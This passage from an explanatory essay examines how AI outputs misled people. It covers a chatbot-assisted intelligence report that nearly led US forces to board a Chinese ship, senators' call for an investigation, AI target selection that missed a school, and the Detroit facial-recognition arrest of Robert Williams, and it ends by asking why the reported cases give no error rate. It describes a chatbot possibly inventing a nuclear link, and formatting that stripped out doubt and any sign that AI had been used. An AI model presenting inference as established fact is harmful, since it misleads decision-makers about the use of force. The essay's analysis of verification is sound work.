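| The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence | Which source supported which statement, and any harmless explanation for the cargo |
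| AI put the finding into the standard format | Words of doubt, the difference between a source's statement and the chatbot's inference, and any mention of AI |
| The analyst circulated the report | The chance for readers to question the analyst or see the chatbot's answer |
| Forces prepared to board | The time left to find a second source |

The published facts are compatible with several kinds of error. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection, misread an entry in the manifest, or combined two true but unrelated statements. It may also have repeated a mistake in the intelligence that the analyst gave it. These errors would require different remedies. Accurate citations to each passage could have exposed an invention or a misreading, but not an error in the source itself.

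A single number could have misled readers here too, though no account mentions one. Suppose a chatbot flags 90% of real shipments of nuclear components and 1% of ordinary cargoes, so that a flag multiplies the odds by 90. If one ship in 10,000 carries such components, a flagged ship has only a 0.9% chance of carrying them. If earlier intelligence had already put the chance for this ship at one in ten, the flag would raise it to 91%. But the chatbot's input included some of that intelligence, so the analyst could not count it in both the starting odds and the flag.

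Although the second use of AI concerned only the format, it could still have misled readers. According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable. They know that such reports usually go through collection and review, and the format suggests that this one had. If the chatbot had written "the cargo could include parts with nuclear uses", and the formatting step had shortened this to "the cargo includes nuclear components", the sentence would have become clearer but much less accurate. Whether anything like this happened is unknown.

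According to CNN's sources, officials learned only at a late stage that AI had helped write the report. This suggests that they had received no earlier notice, or had missed it. British officials in the 2024 election exercise wanted corroboration for AI outputs, but they knew which outputs came from AI. A reader who doesn't know that has no particular reason to ask for corroboration.

A label and an ICS 206-01 citation would have given the officials an earlier reason to check. It is unclear whether either sourcing rule applied to the analyst. ODNI lets each intelligence agency decide which types of analytic product ICD 206 covers, and a short report from a military command might not be covered.

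CNN's sources said that each part of the government picks its own AI tools and that no common standard exists for verifying the outputs, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The military was expanding its use of these tools at the time. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to give AI models to three million staff at every level of classification.

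The military has neither confirmed nor denied the details. A defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or operational planning. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions. The case therefore depends on CNN's four anonymous sources. That is a reasonable number for a secret operation, but readers can't tell how many of them knew about the chatbot first-hand.

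### Calls for an investigation

On 21 September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they cautiously call the ship error a "potential AI-hallucination" and cite reports that a targeting system used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. The letter refers to public reports of both incidents, so it is not independent evidence that either happened as described.

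They also want tradecraft standards strong enough to keep every AI-generated error out of distributed intelligence products. No standard could do this, just as existing ones don't prevent every human error. A more modest rule would require someone to open the original sources before forces act, and an inspector could check whether people had followed it.

The Decoder reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note identifying one of them as a school. A list of the sources behind a target would help in such a case only if it also included records that counted against the target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

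The senators asked the investigators to look for other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that had not become public. This may be the most valuable part of the request. An investigator with full access could recover the prompts, answers and drafts for the ship report and fill in the table's right-hand column with facts.

### Robert Williams and the ninth match

A wrongful arrest in Detroit involved the same kind of loss and is far better documented, because the man sued. In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

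The Michigan State Police compared a poor-quality image from the shop's security video with a database that included driver's licence photographs. The search returned a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and Williams's expired licence photograph came ninth. According to his lawyers, the database also held his current licence photograph, but the search did not return it.

The software ranked eight photographs as closer matches to the thief than the one of Williams, and a newer photograph of Williams did not match closely enough to appear in the results. Both facts were reasons to doubt that he was the thief. The rank also could not show how likely it was that anyone on the list was the thief, because a search returns its best candidates even when the right person is not in the database.

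An examiner compared the candidates by eye and chose Williams. The document sent to Detroit showed only Williams, as an investigative lead, and left out the eight photographs ranked above his. The examiner may have had good reasons to reject those eight, but a detective reading the lead could not assess the reasons or even tell that higher-ranked candidates had been rejected.

The document carried a warning in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and did not give police probable cause for an arrest. The warning remained on the document at every step, but police still arrested Williams.

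Before the arrest, detectives sought corroboration by showing a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. The contractor had seen the thief only in the video. The software had already selected Williams because he resembled the man in that video, so anyone comparing the photographs with it was likely to choose him whether or not he was guilty. In the linkage formula, m and u were nearly equal, so the line-up should have changed the odds very little.

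Police then asked a judge for an arrest warrant. Their request mentioned the face search and the line-up but, according to Williams's lawyers, left out the rank and the poor quality of the image. The search and the line-up would have looked to the judge like two separate pieces of evidence. This case differs from the ship's in many ways, including that the Detroit police knew software had supplied the name, but in both cases people acted on a document that contained a conclusion and too little of the evidence for doubting it.

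Detroit settled the case in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or put someone found by a face search in a photo line-up without independent evidence connecting that person to the crime. The second rule prevents officers from relying only on a witness who notices the same resemblance as the search did. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used face searches to obtain warrants.

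### Why these cases give no error rate

Each of these failures became public through an unusual event. Edward Snowden leaked the NSA's slides, officers talked to a reporter about Lavender, four people described the ship to CNN, and Williams had lawyers who could demand documents. An error that nobody noticed, or that an agency corrected quietly, would not appear in a list like this.

If one agency issues 10,000 AI-assisted reports and another issues 1,000, and each makes 100 errors, their error rates are 1% and 10%. If each discovers ten of its errors and one of those ten reaches a newspaper, the public sees one failure from each. An agency that checked its work thoroughly might discover all 100 errors, have several leak, and look less competent than agencies that checked less.

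False alarms also get more publicity than missed links. A false alarm that sends soldiers towards a ship makes a dramatic story, but when software fails to connect Tarvik with Osmere, the machine tools arrive and there is no event to report. The known cases are therefore almost no help in assessing missed links, which could be more common than false ones. They also don't show how often AI found something true that people would have missed, because agencies rarely publicise successes that depend on secret sources.

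The recorded cases show that certain failures are possible and where to look for them. To estimate how common they are, an agency would have to keep every output, including those that analysts rejected, and check a random sample against the original sources. Abraham's sources described a test of this type for Lavender, although its definition of a correct answer was doubtful and the threshold later changed. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen outputs and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 1%. A sample of that size would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs, so an agency would also need to check every output that could lead to the use of force.
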